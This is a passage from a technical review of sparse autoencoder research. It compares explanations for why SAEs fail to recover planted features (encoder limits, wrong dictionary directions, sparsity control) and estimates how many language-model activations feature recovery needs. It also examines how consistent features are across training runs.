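So A_ij = 0 for every pair of different features. The diagonal entries are nonzero because code i has to respond to feature i, and A therefore has rank N. But F has only d rows, so the rank of A is at most d, which is a contradiction when N is greater than d.

The amortisation gap is the difference between an SAE's codes and the best sparse codes for the same dictionary. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), it is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for each activation.

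The theorem covers only the worst case. The size of the errors on a typical sample depends on the interference between features. In Plascencia's experiment, about 8 of 256 features are active in 64 dimensions, with strengths between 1 and 2. If the encoder's weights were the true directions, the interference on each code would have a standard deviation of about 0.54. A cut-off at 1, the strength of the weakest active features, would let through about eight false codes per sample, as many as there are true ones. Better weights could reduce the interference but not remove it.

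O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active in each sample. They matched learned codes to true ones and averaged the absolute correlations, so a perfect score is 1. The experiments differed in what information the methods were given in advance.

| Known in advance | Result |
|---|---|
| True codes, as training targets | An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE's encoder |
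| True dictionary | An encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's, and optimising each sample's codes separately scored highest |
| Neither | Sparse coding, which optimises the codes throughout training, scored over 10% higher on the codes and about 10% higher on the dictionary |

With the true dictionary, only the encoder can cause the gap. But when the SAE learned its own dictionary, optimising the codes afterwards gave about the same score as using the SAE's encoder. The training set had 64 samples per feature, far more than AMP would need according to the replica equations, so a shortage of samples probably does not explain the difference.

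The absolute scores are harder to interpret because O'Neill and colleagues drew the active codes from a standard normal distribution, so half were negative, and a ReLU cannot output negative values. Even an encoder that returned every positive code exactly and zero otherwise would score only about 0.73. The synthetic problem was also very small, although the advantage of a hidden layer grew slightly in a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and known codes.

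A more flexible encoder also seemed to help on a real network. On activations from GPT-2 small, features from an SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder had a median interpretability score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for an ordinary SAE. Sparse coding did no better than the ordinary SAE, but O'Neill and colleagues think they trained it poorly. These scores don't measure whether any of the methods recovered the network's own features.

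### Replacing the encoder after training

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, asked whether an SAE's dictionary would work better with a different encoder. They kept the trained dictionary F fixed and replaced the encoder with FISTA, a fast algorithm for the LASSO problem. For each activation y, FISTA starts from c = 0 and repeats three steps.

1. Extrapolate from the last two estimates: q = c + β(c − c_old).
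2. Correct for the part of y still unexplained: r = q + ηFᵀ(y − Fq).
3. Apply a soft threshold of ηλ to r to get the new c.

The weight β increases towards one as the algorithm runs, and the step size η is small enough to prevent overshooting. The first round is a linear map followed by a threshold, much like an SAE's encoder. Later rounds remove interference by subtracting the current codes' reconstruction from the input. FISTA has no Onsager term and is subject to the L1 limit, but it converges for any dictionary.

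In the main comparison, ten features were active in each sample and the training set had 5,000 samples. The scores are again average correlations with the true codes.

| Dictionary | How the codes are found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True dictionary | FISTA | at least 0.95 |
| Learned by alternating between FISTA and dictionary updates (DL-FISTA) | FISTA | about 0.75 to 0.95, lower on the largest problems |
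| Learned by an SAE | The SAE's encoder | about 0.15 to 0.4 |
| Learned by an SAE | FISTA | about 0.15 to 0.4 |

Starting FISTA from the SAE's codes instead of from zero made no difference, as expected for a convex problem. Changing λ helped a little. With 5,000 features, the best λ raised the score from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, while FISTA with the true dictionary reached about 0.95. Barin-Pacela and colleagues concluded that the learned directions, not the encoder, limit recovery.

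The largest problems cannot support that conclusion. They had 5,000 or 10,000 features but only 5,000 samples, which is at most one sample per feature. The counting bound π* is always above one, so no algorithm could have recovered those dictionaries exactly. DL-FISTA also failed on these problems. With 5,000 features, the average cosine similarity between its directions and the true ones was only about 0.25.

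Problems with 100 features are more informative, and their results depend on the type of SAE. For the TopK SAE, the encoder was the main limit on recovery. The SAE learned good directions, with an average similarity of 0.93, but only about half of the codes it activated were correct. FISTA scored about 0.87 with the same dictionary, even on combinations of features that were missing from the training data. The TopK encoder scored only about 0.35 to 0.45 in the tests that varied the number of samples.

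The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs learned wrong directions, but they also activated about 90% of their codes. Their training used a sparsity penalty of 0.0001, compared with 0.1 for FISTA. The two losses may be scaled differently, but too weak a penalty could plausibly explain such dense codes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the penalty λ only in FISTA, so their test does not rule out this explanation.

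Replacing the encoder after training also cannot undo its effect on the dictionary. If interference corrupts the codes during training, the dictionary adapts to the wrong codes. DL-FISTA, which uses accurate codes throughout training, learned much better directions from the same data. So did the method of Choi and colleagues, which optimises each sample's codes. A weak encoder may therefore limit recovery by causing the dictionary to learn the wrong directions.

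### More samples

In another experiment, Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied only the number of samples, with 100 features in 47 dimensions and ten active per sample. DL-FISTA's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000, and then levelled off. For these values, this is consistent with the counting bound of about 127 samples and with the older equations' prediction that AMP needs a little over 200. But the experiment tested too few sample sizes to locate the transition. The active codes were also uniform between 0 and 1, while the AMP prediction assumes Gaussian ones.

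The SAEs showed no such transition. ReLU and TopK levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 samples, or 1,000 per feature. JumpReLU fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. In these settings, more data did not overcome whatever limited the SAEs' recovery.

In a smaller example, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained SAEs on three features in two dimensions, leaving out samples in which features 1 and 3 were active together. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder made its codes nearly perfect on the combinations in the training data. But when features 1 and 3 did occur together, the SAE still encoded the activation using pairs from training. FISTA avoids this error if it has the true dictionary, because it solves for each sample's code separately, without relying on past combinations.

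### Solutions where training can stop

A theoretical explanation for wrong directions comes from Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They consider features so rare that almost every non-empty sample contains only one. The reconstruction loss is then approximately

Σᵢ mᵢ ‖fᵢ − W_dec σ(W_enc fᵢ)‖²,

where σ is the activation function and mᵢ depends on how often and how strongly feature i occurs alone. The loss is zero whenever the SAE reconstructs each feature direction correctly. Many dictionaries can do that without containing a single true feature. In one of their examples, an SAE reconstructs four features almost perfectly using directions that match none of them.

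This proves that the reconstruction loss does not identify the features. The data may still identify them, because the approximation drops the samples with several active features and the loss has no sparsity penalty.

Tang and colleagues also show how training could get stuck above the minimum. If the set of codes that each feature activates stays fixed, the loss is convex in the encoder and decoder separately, but not in both together. For example, two perpendicular features might activate the same code while a second code is dead. The best decoder direction for the shared code is halfway between the features, and given that direction, its encoder weights are optimal. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder therefore cannot reduce the loss, although a dictionary with one code per feature would have zero loss.

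They call such a point a partial minimum and prove that one exists for every way of dividing the features among the codes, if an encoder can produce the division and at least one code responds to several features. But training may still escape a partial minimum because it changes the encoder and decoder at the same time. The theorem does not show how often training ends at one.

To test the theory, Tang and colleagues built the Linear Representation Bench. By default, it has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions and 100,000 samples. Each feature is active in 1% of the samples, and the SAEs have 16,000 codes. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered about 84% to 85% of the features, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs recovered none. The ReLU SAE had about 2,800 active codes per sample and the TopK SAE had 54, compared with 10 truly active features.

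All these SAEs begin with a linear encoder, so a linear encoder does not by itself prevent an SAE from learning a dictionary. On this benchmark, how an SAE limits its active codes mattered more. The features are only mildly compressed, with 1.3 per dimension.

Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which adds a penalty that pulls some of the SAE's encoder and decoder directions towards known features. With 100 of the 1,000 true directions as anchors, recovery by the three successful types of SAE rose by 1.4 to 6 percentage points. Part of this gain comes from the anchors themselves, because an SAE that finds 85% of the features would miss about 15 of the 100 anchors, and supplying those adds about 1.5 points. The average gain was about 3 points, so recovery of the other features also improved slightly.

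For ReLU SAEs, anchoring left recovery at 0% in one test but raised it to 85.5% in another of the same size. The higher figure is hard to believe, because the average best match in that test was only 0.29. If 85.5% of the features had matches above 0.9, the average would be at least 0.77.

### A training rule with a recovery guarantee

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* proposes directly controlling how often each code fires, without a sparsity penalty. The SAE learns its weights from the reconstruction error, while a separate rule called bias adaptation adjusts the encoder's offsets. This rule lowers a code's offset if the code fires more often than a target rate, and raises it if the code almost never fires. A version for real networks divides the codes into groups with different target rates, so that some can specialise in common features and others in rare ones.

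A strongly negative offset helps a code learn a single feature, because the code then fires only on samples that point roughly in its direction. These samples are more likely than average to contain the feature closest to the code. Training moves the code towards their average and therefore towards that feature, so a larger share of the samples it fires on next contain the feature.

The paper proves that a simplified version recovers every feature with high probability over random Gaussian directions. Each feature ends up with at least one code whose cosine similarity to it approaches one. The simplified version has a fixed offset, uses a smooth approximation of ReLU, and keeps the codes' outputs so small that each code learns independently of the others. The number of training steps does not grow with the size of the problem.

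The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The data contain no noise, and the codes are non-negative.
- The number of active features per sample stays fixed as N grows.
- All features are about equally common, and each is strong in a fair share of its samples.
- Of the samples that contain one feature, well under 1/√N also contain any particular other feature.
- The SAE is very wide.

The fourth condition excludes nested features, because a child always occurs with its parent. If two features occur together even once, each must also appear in many more than √N samples to keep the fraction below 1/√N. With a fixed number of active features, the number of samples then has to grow faster than N^(3/2). This is similar to the clustering guarantee of Arora and colleagues and far above the linear growth predicted for AMP.

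The required width is the theorem's least realistic condition. Since the codes learn independently, each feature needs a code whose random starting direction is close enough to it. For three active features of equal strength, the theorem requires at least roughly N^2.5 codes for N features, which is about a million for 256 features. Far fewer were enough in simulations where the codes learned together. When one code learns a feature, it removes that feature from the reconstruction error, so the other codes are less likely to learn it again.

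One simulation used 256 features in 48 dimensions, 3 active features and 2,048 codes. Recovery fell sharply as the rate at which features occurred together approached 1/√N, or 1/16 for N = 256 features. So the co-occurrence condition seems to limit the method itself, not just the proof. On activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, the grouped version reconstructed about as well as TopK at the same sparsity and learned more consistent features across random starts. SAEs with an L1 penalty were even more consistent in three of four comparisons, though consistency alone does not show that the features are correct.

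### Comparing the explanations

The table shows which cause each result supports.

| Result | Cause it supports | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|
| A linear encoder does worse than per-sample optimisation with the true dictionary | Encoder | The tests were very small |
| FISTA improves the codes on a TopK dictionary with 100 features | Encoder | The scores come from separate tests |
| FISTA does not rescue ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries | Wrong directions | The sparsity penalty may have been too weak |
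| DL-FISTA learns good directions where ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs do not | Encoder or training | Both the encoder and the training procedure differ |
| TopK finds most features on the Linear Representation Bench and ReLU finds none | Training, through the control of sparsity | There is little superposition |
| Bias adaptation recovers planted features | Training | The features rarely occur together |

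Wrong dictionary directions are the immediate cause of many of the failures, but they result from training. The evidence suggests that poorly controlled sparsity and inaccurate codes during training both contribute, and that how much each matters depends on the type of SAE.

Running an SAE, K-SVD and a bilinear AMP algorithm such as BiG-AMP on the same data would better distinguish between the explanations. Parker and colleagues have already compared K-SVD with BiG-AMP, so the SAE would be the main addition. Plascencia's generator without nesting would be a good test case, because no SAE recovered the dictionary on its data. The number of samples could range from one to 1,000 per feature, with everything else fixed.

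If K-SVD and AMP both succeeded where the SAE failed, the data would be sufficient and the SAE's encoder or training would have caused the failure. If only AMP succeeded, it probably did so because it uses the codes' distribution and the uncertainty in its estimates. If all three failed, the problem might be computationally hard at that size, but AMP might also have failed because its approximations are less reliable in 64 dimensions.

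Training a second SAE from the true dictionary, with a matching encoder, would help show whether the training or the loss limits recovery. If this SAE stayed near the true directions while randomly started SAEs ended elsewhere with a higher loss, training would be failing to find a better solution. If it moved away from them as its loss fell, the SAE's objective, given its encoder and penalty, would be lower at a wrong dictionary than at the true one.

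## Applying the thresholds to language-model activations

Researchers who apply the thresholds to a language model know the number of dimensions and how many activations they have recorded. They have to guess almost everything else, including the number of features, their firing rates and the noise, all of which the experimenter chooses with planted data.

| Quantity | Value in the example below | Can researchers measure it? |
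|---|---|---|
| Dimensions, d | 4,096 | Yes |
| Samples, P | varies | Yes, but tokens from the same text share features, so they are not fully independent samples |
| Features, N | 1,000,000 | No. Researchers choose the SAE's width, which may be far from N |
| Active features per sample, ρN | 100 | No. The number of active codes depends on the SAE's sparsity setting |
| Noise relative to signal, Δ/ρ | 0 to 1 | Only a rough upper limit |

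The ratios α and π both depend on N, so researchers cannot measure them either. The variance that an SAE leaves unexplained gives an upper limit on the noise. If an SAE explains 80% of the variance and the rest is noise, Δ/ρ is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Some of the unexplained variance usually comes from features that the SAE missed or estimated inaccurately, so the true noise is probably lower.

### A worked example

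Suppose a layer stores a million features in 4,096 dimensions, with 100 active on each token. Then α ≈ 0.004 and ρ = 0.0001. Without noise, the counting bound π* is about 1.03 samples per feature, so about 1.03 million activations could determine the dictionary in principle.

AMP needs far more samples. It can build on slight initial information about the dictionary only above π_F, which without noise is 1/α ≈ 244 samples per feature, or about 240 million activations. If the noise is as strong as the signal (Δ = ρ), the threshold rises fourfold to about 980 million.

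These figures are rough, because π_F comes from the approximate replica equations and AMP may need more samples than π_F implies. They also depend heavily on the guess for N. The noiseless threshold is N²/d, so ten million features would require 24 billion activations.

If the directions were random and known, L1 minimisation would need only about 1,300 dimensions here, so sparsity would not be an obstacle. If the dictionary is unknown, the clustering guarantee of Arora and colleagues would cover only about eight active features, ignoring constants.

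### Published training runs

Researchers typically train SAEs on hundreds of millions to billions of activations, according to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used 500 million activations from Pythia-160M, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used up to 10 billion from GPT-2. The last column of the table gives the largest number of features for which each run reaches the noiseless π_F.

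| Run | Dimensions | SAE codes | Activations | Activations per code | Largest N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, widest SAE | 4,096 | 131,072 | 90 million | 690 | 0.6 million |
| Song and colleagues | 768 | 16,384 | 500 million | 31,000 | 0.6 million |
| Bricken and colleagues, widest SAE | 512 | 131,072 | 8 billion | 61,000 | 2.0 million |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, longest run | 768 | 16,384 | 10 billion | 610,000 | 2.8 million |

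If the true number of features equalled the number of codes, every run would exceed π_F by a factor of at least 20. Too few samples could plausibly explain failure only if a layer has hundreds of thousands of features or more, or if many of its features are rare.

Noise has little effect on this. The main SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues explain 89% of the variance, so even if the remaining 11% were all noise, π_F would rise by only about 26%.

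### How real activations differ from the model

Unequal firing rates make common features easier to learn and rare ones harder. If all the other features count as noise, a feature that fires at rate p needs (ρ/p)² times as many samples as one that fires at the average rate ρ. If firing rates in the worked example are inversely proportional to rank, the middle-ranked feature fires about one-seventh as often as average and needs about 12.6 billion activations.

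That figure assumes the student has learned nothing else. If it has already learned the more common half of the features and subtracted them, the remaining features account for only 5% of the signal variance. With noise at 12% of the signal, learning the same feature takes only about 360 million activations. Unequal rates could therefore help a method that first learns the common features accurately, but hurt one that leaves errors when subtracting them.

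SAEs trained on language-model activations learn features that fire often more consistently than features that fire rarely. Song and colleagues matched the features of two SAEs trained from different random starts. The average cosine similarity between matched features was 0.51 for those that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, and 0.96 for those that fired more than about 27,000 times per million.

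**Hierarchies** make some directions ambiguous no matter how many samples there are. If a child feature fires only when its parent does, the child's direction can tilt within the plane spanned by the two features' directions without making the codes less sparse or the reconstruction worse. Peng and colleagues therefore prove only that a good enough dictionary identifies which inputs activate the parent and which activate the child.

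The SAEs for two text-embedding models detected labelled parents and children best at the two largest widths. For words beginning with "a", the parent's score first fell as the SAE got wider and later recovered. Allowing more active codes in the smaller SAEs removed the drop, so too strict a sparsity limit had probably caused it.

Training a language model might separate the directions of features that often occur together, which would reduce interference below the level for random directions. It might also give related features similar directions, which would make them harder to distinguish. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the second possibility with 4,096 planted features in 768 dimensions. SAEs that allowed negative codes learned dictionaries whose average matched similarity across runs was 0.94 with random directions and 0.80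 with clustered ones.

**An unknown N** makes runs disagree even when the SAE is wide enough. In synthetic tests by Song and colleagues, SAEs with 160 codes found 80 true features with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between two such SAEs was only 0.77 because the spare codes had no unique features left to learn. With 80 codes for 800 features, average similarity to the closest true features fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs fell to 0.60.

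**Curved and multidimensional features** do not fit the planted model. If a network represents the days of the week as points on a circle, no pair of directions in the circle's plane is special. Nelson and colleagues describe SAEs as covering curved shapes with flat patches. A wider SAE can use smaller patches, so the apparent number of features may keep growing with the width.

**Structured error** can do more harm than independent noise of the same variance. Independent noise averages out over many samples. But if the error contains consistent patterns, such as parts of missed features, more samples make those patterns clearer, and an SAE may learn them as features.

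On balance, these departures probably raise the number of samples required, and some make exact recovery impossible. None of them weakens the argument that 240 million activations can be too few for rare features.

### When a network represents all its features

No decoder can find a feature that the network has dropped. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied when the toy model of Elhage and colleagues drops features, using up to thousands of equally important features.

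In one set of experiments, 10,000 features fired equally often, with 50 active on average. In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, even though nothing distinguished them in advance. As the width grew, the fraction of features represented rose continuously until all of them were.

A comparison of two costs explains the transition. With N features, of which K are active on average, leaving out a feature costs an amount proportional to K/N, whatever the width. Representing it causes interference with the others, which costs about

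(K² / (Nd)) log(N/K),

up to a constant. The two costs are comparable when d is of order K log(N/K). Above this width, it pays to represent every feature.

Compressed sensing with a known dictionary has the same scaling. Networks of this kind therefore store roughly as many features as a decoder can recover. In the worked example, K log(N/K) is about 920, so a layer with 4,096 dimensions would be well above the transition, assuming the unknown constant is close to one.

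The match is partly explained by the toy network's training objective, which is to reconstruct every feature through a ReLU. A language model is trained to predict text, and its later layers may need accurate values for only some of the features. The transition is also not evidence about whether anyone can learn the directions from activations alone.

Unequal firing rates raise the critical width, and the rarest features are the last to be represented. A language model could therefore represent its common features fully and drop many rare ones. Guo and colleagues did not test the transition in language models, but they cite some evidence from them, including a finding by Sarkar and Deka that small models distilled from a larger one stop improving at a loss that depends on their width.

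### SAEs trained from different random starts

If training reliably found a network's features, repeating it should give the same dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random initial weights. Paulo and Belrose matched the codes of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a code as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and the encoder and decoder similarities were both at least 0.7.

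Two SAEs with 32,768 codes, trained on 8 billion tokens of Pythia-160M activations, shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,072 codes trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the others. Many unshared features still had clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10.

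Other studies report higher consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in at most 5%. Song and colleagues reached an average similarity of 0.80 on Pythia-160M and argue that high consistency is attainable. These results are compatible with the 42% because the methods differed. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. Song and colleagues averaged similarities instead of applying a cut-off, and chose the settings that gave the highest consistency.

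Agreement between runs takes much longer to develop than good reconstruction. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that, on a small transformer trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data. The similarity between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 passes and levelled off at 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries.

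Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on fewer activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction was close to the reference's at 25 to 50 million activations and only modestly worse at 5 million. The share of features that matched the reference grew much more slowly with more data.

| Activations | Matched features, BatchTopK | Matched features, ReLU |
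|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

These percentages may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues show, the matched features have the same index in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. The smaller runs may also have had fewer training updates, since each activation was used once, although Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of steps fixed.

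More data removes only some of the disagreement. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training set from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that almost never reappeared fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

The type of SAE matters too. With about 60 active codes, an L1-trained SAE had almost no such features, compared with 10% for TopK, but it explained less of the variance (83% versus 89%). In the conference version of their paper, Paulo and Belrose (2026) suggest that TopK's abrupt switching between codes may make training less consistent.

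### Attempts to make SAEs identifiable

Nelson and colleagues asked under what conditions two training runs must agree. They prove that the dictionaries and codes are nearly the same, up to order and sign, if four conditions hold:

- Both SAEs reconstruct the data almost perfectly.
- Features that are active on the same samples, or on pairs of samples, have sufficiently different directions.
- The features occur in varied combinations.
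- Their strengths vary enough within each combination.

Guided by this theorem, they changed the TopK SAE by allowing negative codes, penalizing similarity between active directions, and replacing the one-pass encoder with five rounds of refinement. The table shows the average similarity between dictionaries from different runs.

| SAE | Planted data, random directions | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
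| TopK | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Negative codes allowed | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Similarity penalty added | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Five-round encoder added | 0.999 | 0.80 |

The planted codes could be negative, which put ordinary TopK at a disadvantage in the first column. On these data, the better encoder made the runs agree almost perfectly and nearly eliminated the reconstruction error. On Pythia-160M, it gave the lowest reconstruction error but also the lowest agreement between runs. The SAEs had only 4,096 codes and were trained on 512 million activations, or 125,000 per code.

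Even a consistent dictionary would not guarantee consistent codes. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, a second encoder can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different features. Identifying which features are present in a particular sentence therefore requires checking the codes as well as the directions.

### Does a true dictionary exist?

This evidence could mean that a true dictionary exists and training fails to find it. Ordinary SAEs disagree even on planted data, where a true dictionary exists by construction. On real activations, agreement grows with training and is higher for common features, as one would expect if SAEs were gradually approaching the same dictionary.

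Peng and colleagues provide the strongest support for this view. In their SAEs with 4,096 codes, about 70% of the directions had close matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 codes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal components, so similarity between the collections does not fully explain the overlap.

Their theory also predicts which features an SAE should find when it has fewer codes than there are features. With the right sparsity setting, the SAE should recover any feature that fires often enough compared with the combined rate of all the features too rare to get a code. Different SAEs could then learn the same frequent features but differ in the rest. But the theory assumes that a sparse dictionary exists, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their uniqueness theorem does not prove this.

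The other reading is that no unique dictionary exists. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the network uses. They found that wider SAEs agree less with each other, which is hard to explain if extra codes just reveal more of the same true features. The first reading is still possible, because the additional features would be rarer and harder to learn.

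Gerasimov and colleagues offer a more specific version of the second reading. Features that rarely reappear individually still span similar subspaces together in different runs, so SAEs may be learning different axes for the same subspace. However, these subspaces are large, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of GPT-2's 768.

Their synthetic test also supports the first reading as much as the second. They planted 80 features with generic directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs consistently found the 80, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Grouping the samples in a different way partly recovered the 20, so the SAEs had missed information that was in the data.

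Consistency between runs cannot settle the question by itself. If two runs disagree about which features are real, at least one is wrong or incomplete, but a correct answer may still exist. Runs that agree may share the same mistake. For example, an L1 penalty can consistently favour merging a child feature with its parent. In a control by Gerasimov and colleagues, almost none of the features were stable on a GPT-2 with random weights, so the agreement on the trained model reflects something the model learned.

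The evidence best fits a mixed picture in which many common features are probably well-defined directions, while some rarer or multidimensional structure may have no preferred set of axes. To test this, researchers could generate synthetic data from a known dictionary, matching a real layer's dimension, firing rates and unexplained variance, and train the same SAEs on both datasets. If the SAEs differed from each other by a similar amount on both, training failures alone could account for the differences. If they differed much more on the real layer, that would suggest its activations do not come from a dictionary of this kind.
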